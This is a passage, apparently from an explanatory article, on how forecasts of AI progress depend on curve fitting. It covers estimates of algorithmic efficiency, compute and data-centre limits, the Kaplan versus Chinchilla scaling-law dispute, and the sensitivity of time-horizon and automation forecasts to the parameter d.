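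They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for processing text, across a range of scales and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Allowing for this, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, mostly from the switch to transformers. Over 11 years, a 100-fold gain works out to 1.5 times a year and a 6,930-fold gain to 2.2 times a year. Both can be correct, the first as an upper limit for small systems and the second for systems at the frontier.

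If the old design has exponent α₁ and the new one α₂, with the same floor, switching cuts the compute needed by a factor proportional to *C*^(α₂/α₁ − 1), so the saving depends on scale. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the power is 0.2, and a design that saves a factor of 5 at 10¹⁸ operations would save a factor of about 80 at 10²⁴. If compute grows fivefold a year, the saving grows by 38% a year even if researchers discover nothing new.

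Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore result from using more compute. In that case *q* has no single value for a given year, and multiplying separate trends in compute and efficiency could give a misleading forecast if compute growth slowed. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that scale accounts for about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language systems also depends on the assumption that compute and efficiency can be separated.

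*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated algorithmic efficiency from benchmark scores and found faster gains than earlier studies, though its results were broadly consistent with theirs. This partly supports the earlier estimates, but the method still requires a model of how compute affects capability, and its results may also depend on scale.

Research on new methods also needs compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among those that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow innovation dramatically.

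Estimates of growth in compute and in efficiency depend on the statistical model in different ways. For compute, analysts mostly disagree about which systems and operations to include, and they could resolve much of the disagreement if developers published their figures. Full disclosure would improve estimates of efficiency but not settle them, because analysts would still have to estimate how the old methods would perform at today's scale.

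### What chips, money and construction allow

Analysts can also check a compute trend against the resources it would require. *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year and the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year. The product of the two is 5.2, close to the growth in compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. If costs kept growing 3.5 times a year, they would rise about 500-fold in five years, to about $500 billion in 2029.

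Developers are already stretching their finances. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Spending on compute is still growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The supply of chips sets a firmer limit, because no training run can use more chips than exist. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If that rate holds and the largest training run grows 5-fold a year, the run's size relative to new supply doubles annually and rises 32-fold in five years. This can continue for a while because much of the world's capacity lies outside the leading developers, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use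 most AI compute* argues.

Data centre capacity is a more direct check. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, it could perform 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations, about nine times Grok 4's total. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach that level in late November 2026. The hardware was therefore sufficient to stay on the trend until then, whether or not anyone used it for a training run of that size.

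Staying on the trend will become harder. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, only 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2. Another site could overtake Hyperion, but it would probably have to be under way already, because gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build. Developers can also combine several sites for one training run.

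Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of recent growth in training compute to longer training runs, and describes runs much longer than a year as unlikely. Without that third, growth would fall from 4.8 times a year to about 2.8. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer to complete, and that investors facing uncertain returns will prefer to expand in steps. However, *Trends in AI* projects that current trends in compute and cost will continue through 2030.

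*Slowdown After 2028* estimates growth from two data points instead of a curve fitted to past training runs. It compares the roughly 24,000 chips used for GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips planned for a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The site's total speed would be about 160 times higher, which is equivalent to growth of 3.55 times a year. Over five years, that rate gives a 560-fold increase, less than a fifth of what the trend of 5 times a year implies.

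## Scaling laws: when experiments can settle what curve fitting cannot

Scaling laws relate an AI system's error to its size, training data or compute rather than to the date, so researchers can test rival curves by training new systems. Such tests largely resolved a dispute over how to divide compute between size and data.

### The best use of a budget

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula that most later work uses:

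*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss after training, *N* is the number of weights (the adjustable numbers inside the AI system), and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. AI researchers usually call the weights parameters, the word statisticians use for *A* and α. The floor *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the system's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data.

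Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a budget of *C* operations leaves *D* = *C*/(6*N*) tokens for a system of size *N*. The loss is then

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*(6*N*/*C*)^β

A larger *N* reduces the second term and increases the third. Setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives

α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

At this point, making the system 1% larger gains as much as the lost data costs. Substituting for *D* and solving gives the best size:

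*N* = (α*A*/β*B*)^(1/(α+β)) × (*C*/6)^(β/(α+β))

The best size therefore grows as *C* to the power β/(α+β), and the best amount of data as *C* to the power α/(α+β). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half.

For example, we can use the values from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. DeepMind's Gopher used about 5.76 × 10²³ operations, so *C*/6 is 9.6 × 10²². The exponent is 0.3658/0.7136, or 0.513, and the two factors are 0.1196 and 6.04 × 10¹¹. The best size is their product, 72 billion weights, which leaves 1.33 trillion tokens. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) separately fitted another dataset and got 70 billion weights and 1.37 trillion tokens for the same budget.

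The formula predicts a loss of 1.974 for this division and 2.000 for Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A run that divided its compute better between weights and tokens could have reached 2.000 with about half of Gopher's compute.

### Two incompatible recommendations

Gopher was so large partly because of earlier advice. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.73 for size, which leaves 0.27 for data. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the system 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. The developers of GPT-3 and several later systems followed this advice.

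Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 AI systems, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and estimated the exponent for size in three ways. First, they recorded the loss throughout each training run and found which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the size within each and found the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted the formula above to the final losses. The estimates were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so size and data should grow at about the same rate as compute increases.

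For a training budget of 10²¹ operations, Kaplan's law predicts an optimal model size of 4.68 billion weights, and Hoffmann's predicts 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one did better. The predictions move further apart as budgets grow, because optimal size rises with the 0.73 power of compute in Kaplan's law and the 0.50 power in Hoffmann's. At Gopher's budget, they differ by a factor of seven, at roughly 480 billion and 70 billion weights.

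Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. But they had also improved the training algorithm, so some of the gain may have come from that rather than from how they divided compute between weights and tokens. The comparison at 10²¹ operations used the same settings for both systems, so it isolates the effect of size better, but at a much smaller scale.

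### Finding the causes by rerunning the experiment

Chinchilla's success suggested that its scaling advice was better than that of Kaplan and colleagues, but did not explain why the two differed. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older procedure on small systems and then corrected its choices one after another. The table gives their results for one of two datasets.

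| Procedure | Exponent for size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| As in Kaplan's study | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small systems | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also lower the learning rate during each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Constant learning rate, but settings tuned for each size | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The exponent in the first row is higher than Kaplan's published 0.73 because the published figure already included a correction for one training setting. Without that correction, Kaplan's figure was 0.88.

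The last layer turns the system's internal calculations into predictions. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the larger systems in the study and by about 90% for the smallest, which changes the line's slope. The warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long warm-up for every system. Small systems needed extra data to complete it, so the best size at low compute budgets looked too small and the line looked too steep.

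Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed their disagreement with Kaplan's study on how that study lowered the learning rate later in training. When Porian and colleagues corrected this, the exponent fell only from 0.602 to 0.571, and they reached 0.497 without lowering the rate at all.

R² is above 0.99 in every row, and the 95% interval in the first row runs only from 0.82 to 0.85. The faulty procedure produced an almost perfectly straight line and a narrow interval around the wrong slope. Comparing curves fitted to Kaplan's data could not have revealed the problem, because the errors were in the data.

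*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted embedding weights, which convert tokens into numbers the system can process. These weights make up a large share of a small system but a negligible share of a large one. Pearce and Song took the formula fitted to Hoffmann's data, left out the embedding weights and simulated systems of the sizes Kaplan had studied. The exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny systems and got an exponent of 0.49 with all weights counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

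Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues about how much each error mattered. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to counting, while the first correction that Porian and colleagues make to the count closes less than 40% of it. The results differ partly because Pearce and Song were explaining an exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected figure. Both teams agree that the right exponent is close to 0.5.

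### A faulty fit to good data

Hoffmann's third method gave an optimal model size of 40 billion weights at Gopher's compute budget, well below the other two methods' estimates. Its interval for the exponent ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500.

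Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the same formula. Their exponent was 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, in line with the first two methods. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their software had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and that the smaller numbers made the search for the best fit stop too early. Their paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

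The formula was adequate, except for a few systems trained on very little data for their size, so it was not the reason one of the three methods disagreed with the others.

The mistake would also have done little harm. According to the corrected formula, a 40-billion-weight system trained with Gopher's compute budget has a loss only 0.003 above the minimum, which is like wasting about 11% of the compute. Training 480 billion weights, as Kaplan advised, would waste roughly 70%. Loss changes little near the best size, so the exact best size is hard to find but also matters less.

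The functional form mattered little in the dispute over model size and data, since both sides used a power law. It mattered much more in a second dispute, over how fast loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.057, while Hoffmann's data imply 0.155 to 0.178. Pearce and Song attributed the difference partly to how parameters were counted and the small scale of Kaplan's experiments, and partly to the loss floor *E*, which Kaplan's curve did not have.

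### A floor or a slower decline

A curve that is flattening towards a floor can look like a power law that falls more slowly but has no floor. If developers always choose the best size, the fitted formula from the worked example gives a loss of 2.553 at 10²⁰ operations and 2.306 at 10²¹. A power law without a floor can pass through both values and differ from the original curve by at most about 0.4% between them. At 10²⁴ operations, however, the power law predicts a loss of 1.70 and the original curve predicts 1.96. If the original curve is right, no amount of compute could reduce the loss to 1.70, because the floor is 1.82.

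With runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations, the same comparison gives a gap of about 4% in the middle of the range, which is much easier to detect. The power law's exponent over this range is 0.060, close to Kaplan's 0.057. Researchers can widen the range whenever they can afford to.

Even when a formula includes a floor, the floor's height is hard to estimate. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to four published sets of training runs by the standard procedure, then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of the spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible score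 still differed by a factor of 75.

These factors are worst cases, not probability intervals, and even large ones correspond to small errors in loss. Under the formula from the worked example, 300 times Gopher's compute would bring the loss to 1.874, and another 14-fold increase would lower it by only 0.02. A forecast of the loss could therefore be accurate to about 1% even if a forecast of the compute needed to reach it was wrong by a factor of 14.

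### Choices that papers leave out

Other researchers could find Kaplan's and Hoffmann's errors because both papers described their methods in detail. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that many omit such details. Forty-five fitted a specific law, but only 28 described how, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 released their scores or trained systems. Fifteen did not explain how they counted weights or operations, the choice that accounts for much of the Kaplan dispute. Most papers that reported how many data points they fitted used fewer than 50.

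The choice of systems to train can matter as much as the choice of formula. If every system is trained on 20 tokens per weight, the formula becomes *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(20*N*)^β. When α and β are nearly equal, the last two terms have nearly the same shape, so the data can determine their sum but not how much each term contributes. The fit is then of little use for predicting the performance of systems with a different ratio of tokens to weights.

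*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested this by fitting formulas to systems with a single ratio of tokens to parameters, then predicting the loss at other ratios. The average R² was 0.78 for Hoffmann's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's, in which the effects of size and data interact. Part of the error in Kaplan's formula came from fitting searches that barely moved from their starting values, another case in which a software failure can be mistaken for a flaw in the formula.

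In *Skaling* (2026), Videau and colleagues combined features of both formulas. When they fitted an L-shaped subset of the runs in one dataset, Hoffmann's formula had an error of 9.8 on distant runs and the new one had an error of 1.6. When they fitted the full set, the errors were nearly the same, at 2.5 and 2.3. A better formula can partly make up for badly chosen experiments, but it may help little when the experiments are well chosen.

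Hoffmann's formula is still not a reliable guide to much larger runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicted. More flexible formulas are now common. Their extra parameters improve the fit even when they don't improve predictions, so *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) judges formulas mainly by how well they extrapolate. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of AI systems for robots, fitted several formulas to systems with up to 2 billion weights and tested them on systems with 4 and 8 billion.

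### Power laws that bend

Some quantities don't follow a single power law at any floor. Loss can rise before it falls again, and scores in arithmetic can stay flat and then improve sharply. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero and colleagues proposed a curve made of several power laws joined smoothly. With one break it is

*y* = *a* + *bx*^(−*c*₀) × (1 + (*x*/*d*₁)^(1/*f*₁))^(−*c*₁*f*₁)

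Here *x* is size, data or compute, and *a* is the floor. Well below *d*₁ the last factor is close to 1, so *y* − *a* falls with exponent *c*₀. Well above *d*₁ the exponent is *c*₀ + *c*₁. *f*₁ determines how gradual the change is. Each further break adds a factor with three parameters.

Caballero and colleagues found that this curve extrapolated considerably better than earlier formulas on their collection of tasks. The curve can describe a bend only once it has begun to show in the data. Suppose that *c*₁ is 0.1, *f*₁ is 0.5 and the break lies at ten times the size of the largest run. The break then changes *y* − *a* by only 0.05% at the largest run, but by 37% at 1,000 times that size. Researchers can look for the break by training a larger system, but until they do, they have no more evidence of it than analysts of time horizons have of a distant ceiling.

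### From loss to benchmark scores

People usually care about what an AI system can do, so researchers also try to predict benchmark scores. A common approach first predicts the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. The second step often uses an S-shaped link. For questions with four options, it might be

score = 25% + 75% × σ(*k*(*L*₀ − *L*))

where σ is the logistic function, *L*₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and *k* is the steepness. If *k* is 20 and *L*₀ is 2.0, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss, just 1%, shifts the score by about 7 percentage points near the middle of the curve. Small errors in the first step can thus become large ones in the second, even if the link itself is right.

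The link is often wrong too. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, were too noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. The earlier dispute over emergent abilities concerned only the sudden jumps.

The results also depended on details that seem minor. A score can look better or worse for a given loss depending on which text researchers use to measure the loss. For one reading task, measuring loss on computer code instead of ordinary web text reversed which of two training datasets appeared better. On a common-sense test, one study found a clean trend and another found scores that rose and fell, although the two shared some training data.

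The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and systems, so it isn't a general success rate. Some trends may be missing only because the systems covered too narrow a range of losses. BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one study because its systems had similar losses, but a trend appeared in another study with a wider range. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also reports evidence that loss predicts ability well as long as the training data stay the same. But developers often change their data, so this condition rarely holds across several generations of AI systems.

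### Why this dispute narrowed, and where experiments run out

Porian and colleagues could separate the causes because they could measure or set nearly everything that mattered. They changed the warm-up while keeping the data the same, then changed the next setting. An ecologist cannot rerun 63 years of a bear population's history with the same weather and one predator removed. Johnson had to use extra lags to stand in for things nobody had counted.

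The experiments also took little compute. Each series that Porian and colleagues ran with a constant learning rate took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a 3,000th of the compute used to train Gopher. They then used the fitted laws to choose the settings for one larger run, and its loss matched the predicted trend.

Still, the agreement covers only part of what a scaling law can predict. The finding that size and data should grow at similar rates has held up outside the original setting. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found exponents near 0.50 for diffusion language models, although these needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Hoffmann's law prescribes. The best ratio of tokens to weights varies more between settings, and many developers deliberately exceed it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per weight minimises the loss for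 a given training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The height of the floor, and therefore the loss at much larger scales, remains uncertain.

Only larger runs can reduce that uncertainty, and few researchers can pay for them. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers, only 13 of which reported training a system with more than 2 billion weights, and found no consensus on how far a scaling law can be extrapolated. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none at intermediate scales. They also saw signs that the trend bends at high compute budgets. Their formula leaves this out, so the best model size for very large runs could be smaller than they predicted.

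Developers rarely repeat their largest training runs, so nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance. They also tend to change the data, the model design and the training method from one large run to the next. When a run misses its forecast, that result alone is not enough to tell whether the curve was wrong or these changes moved the model onto a different curve.

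## What the choice of curve does to forecast dates

A forecaster who turns a trend into a date for a milestone has to choose the curve, its present slope and the level at which the milestone counts as reached. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published all three choices. Its members wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems overtake human programmers and then human researchers in 2027. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes the model that replaced the group's original model in December 2025.

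### One parameter and a finite sum

The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. The forecasters extend METR's trend and guess what time horizon such a system would have. They allow for slower growth in compute and staff, and for AI systems speeding up research. A parameter called *d* controls how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last.

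If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

*T* + *Td* + *Td*² + … + *Td*ⁿ⁻¹ = *T*(1 − *d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*)

When *d* is below 1, *dⁿ* shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only *T*/(1 − *d*) months. The horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. When *d* is 1, growth is exponential and that date never comes. (In the full model, *d* applies to the growth in effective compute that each doubling requires, so the sum holds in months only while effective compute grows steadily.)

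Solving for the horizon after *t* months gives

*h* = *h*₀ / (1 − (1 − *d*)*t*/*T*)^*k*, with *k* = ln 2 / ln(1/*d*)

The hyperbola that METR rejected has *d* = 0.5 and *k* = 1. At *d* = 0.92, *k* is about 8.3 and the curve stays close to an exponential for much longer, so METR's comparison is not evidence against that curve.

The table starts from a 40-hour horizon that takes 3.6 months to double, roughly the values for November 2026. It counts a month of work as 167 hours. Eleven doublings bring the horizon to about 41 working years, or a whole career.

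| *d* | Months to a one-month horizon | Months to a career-long horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6.8 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.92 | 7.1 | 27 | 45 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 40 | never |
| 1.08 | 7.7 | 60 | never |

All four curves reach the one-month horizon within four weeks of each other. They differ by more than three years in when they reach a career-long horizon, although every row starts from the same measurements. The last column doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an analyst who started from 40 minutes instead of 40 hours would get the same 24 and 45 months.

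Past data provide little basis for distinguishing between these values of *d*. With *d* = 0.92, a seven-month doubling time shortens to about four months over three years. This acceleration is similar to the one in the earlier example, which could not be reliably detected with data from 15 AI systems.

The dates in the full model are just as sensitive to *d*. With the website's early default settings, raising *d* from 0.92 to 1 delays superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to produce a 2027 arrival, raising *d* from 0.85 to 1 delays it from December 2027 to November 2034. The defaults have since changed from Eli Lifland's parameters to Daniel Kokotajlo's, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

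Kokotajlo, who leads the group, found a similar effect on the forecast date for the Automated Coder. A pure exponential delayed the date by five years, to 2034. But an exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030, so the doubling time mattered almost as much as the choice of curve.

The milestone's level is a third guess. In the original model, one forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and another thought it would need 10 years. With the table's starting values, AI systems reach those two levels 23 months apart if *d* is 1, but 10 months apart if *d* is 0.85. A forecaster who assumes a strong bend can therefore be unsure of the milestone's level and still get a fairly precise date.

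### Whether horizons must become infinite

The AI Futures Project prefers a *d* below 1 because it expects AI systems to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Such a system would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time, so the trend would have to become faster than exponential at some point.

One objection is that time horizons measure how reliably an AI system completes tasks, not whether it outperforms people. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake for each hour a task would take a person. It then completes a *t*-hour task with probability 0.99^*t*, which gives an 80% horizon of about 22 hours. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises the horizon to about 223 hours, and the horizon is infinite only if the risk is zero. If developers halve the risk at regular intervals, the horizon grows almost exactly exponentially.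 People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the system could outperform every human at every task length and still have a finite horizon. The *AI 2027* forecasters had acknowledged this problem in 2025.

An infinite endpoint also leaves the timing open, since growth could stay exponential for ten more doublings before becoming superexponential. A constant *d* rules this out because it ties the endpoint to today's doubling time. Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the argument for an infinite horizon is good, but says there is little data on how sharply the curve will bend upward. Kwa found that changing *d* alone could move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

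The data in the measured range don't support a constant *d* either. No single value of *d* can reproduce how the difficulty of each doubling fell and then rose again around the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives a more concrete reason to expect the curve to bend. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks. AI systems that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some systems managing others. Cotra doubts this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task.

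If Cotra is right, part of the upward bend in time horizons would come from measuring task difficulty in hours of one person's work. A colleague at METR suggested using the time a large team would need instead. The two measures differ little on short tasks but much more on long ones, so horizons could rise sharply in solo hours while growing steadily in team hours.

### A critic of the original model

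In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model. The model's forecasters had given about 40% probability to a curve whose first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before. That curve becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. Another reader had started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026.

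The forecasters had attached no uncertainty to the value of 0.9. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. When titotal ran the forecasters' model backwards, the results implied that AI research was going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the gain from AI assistance at 3% to 30%.

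The forecasters agreed that a chart they had shared did not represent their model's typical output, dropped one argument for superexponential growth and paid titotal $500. Lifland's revised version added uncertainty about *d* and put the chance that growth would eventually become superexponential at about 90%, so the two sides still disagreed about the curve.

The choice of curve changed the AI Futures Project's forecast less than its later revisions to the model did. With median parameters, the old version predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 with the superexponential curve and in September 2028 with the exponential, a difference of 20 months. The new version, also superexponential, predicted December 2031, about five years later than the old superexponential forecast. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of that delay to a lower estimate of the effect of AI assistance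 on research. The estimate fell partly because the old model had neglected diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff, a limit on compute for experiments, and new parameter values each added about a year.

### Forecasts that start from other inputs

Kwa built a model that uses no time horizons, with 8 parameters instead of 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) relates effective compute *Q* directly to *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can automate:

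*f*/(1 − *f*) = (*Q*/*Q*₀)^*v*

*Q* is effective compute, *Q*₀ is the level at which AI systems can automate half the tasks, and *v* sets how fast automation spreads as *Q* grows. At 99% automation, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks is 99, so *Q* must reach 99^(1/*v*) times *Q*₀. Kwa puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2, so effective compute must grow from *Q*₀ by a factor of between about 1,000 and 240 million.

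That wide range narrows when we convert it to years. Kwa's model starts with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency 5-fold, or 13-fold together. At that pace, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The full model also accounts for automation speeding up research and for compute growth slowing down, and its median date for 99% automation is 2032. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the date moves past 2036 only if automation spreads slowly and research also gets much harder.

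Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses and says the model probably can't be tested on earlier years, because AI systems automated very little research before 2025. The curve's shape still determines whether a model gives a date for full automation. Kwa's logistic curve gives none because it approaches 100% automation without reaching it. In the AI Futures Model, the logistic curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so it reaches 100% on a specific date.

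Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, kept the time horizon but tied it to compute instead of the calendar. They assumed that compute for experiments, rather than researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. If horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates, it follows that

growth rate of horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute

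where *c* is a constant and both rates are on the logarithmic scale. If the growth rate of compute halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

OpenAI's own spending projections imply slower growth in compute after about 2028. Accounting for this slowdown moved the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the date was seven years later than the simple trend implied. More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period.

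As a check, they compared AI systems of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A shared straight line between the logarithms of compute and horizon explained 91% of the variation. There was some levelling off at the top, and they don't consider the result decisive. Later evidence counts against a constant *c*. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the recent speed-up at Anthropic, although the public version leaves out the supporting details. A compute slowdown could still delay progress, but the 2019–2025 ratio may not predict by how much.

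By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had begun to rely less on time horizons, saying that nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder needed and that people disagreed strongly about *d*. It preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

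This method depends less on the curve and more on the starting measurement. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true value were 1.1, the same calculation would give 38 months. A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date to the other two, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices.

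### What happened to the dated forecasts

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. In August, after adding newer data and removing some old predictions, the group put the pace at 70–90%. The shortfall was partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping research when the scenario began.

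The original model's early forecast of time horizons was too high mainly because its assumed slope was too steep, at least for 80% horizons. The bend in the curve added only five minutes to the error. The model started in early 2025 from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. After nine months, an exponential gives 60 minutes and the curve with *d* = 0.9 gives 65, before any speedup from automation. METR's best measurement at about that time was 42 minutes.

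Forecasts made from the long-run trend erred in the other direction. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, assuming only slightly more than two doublings. In March, after METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week for November, which is at the top of the January range and less than half the March guess.

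Cotra's first forecast was too low because its assumed slope was too shallow. The second forecast probably relied too much on one noisy measurement. Counting back from 40 hours in November at one doubling every 3.6 months gives about 7 hours in February, which is close to several of Barry's lower estimates for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

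In December 2025, Kokotajlo also thought it more likely than not that the recent trend would slow within a year or two, because developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. By April 2026, he had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Some errors came from the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of about 4. That fivefold error equals 2.3 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the latest rate.

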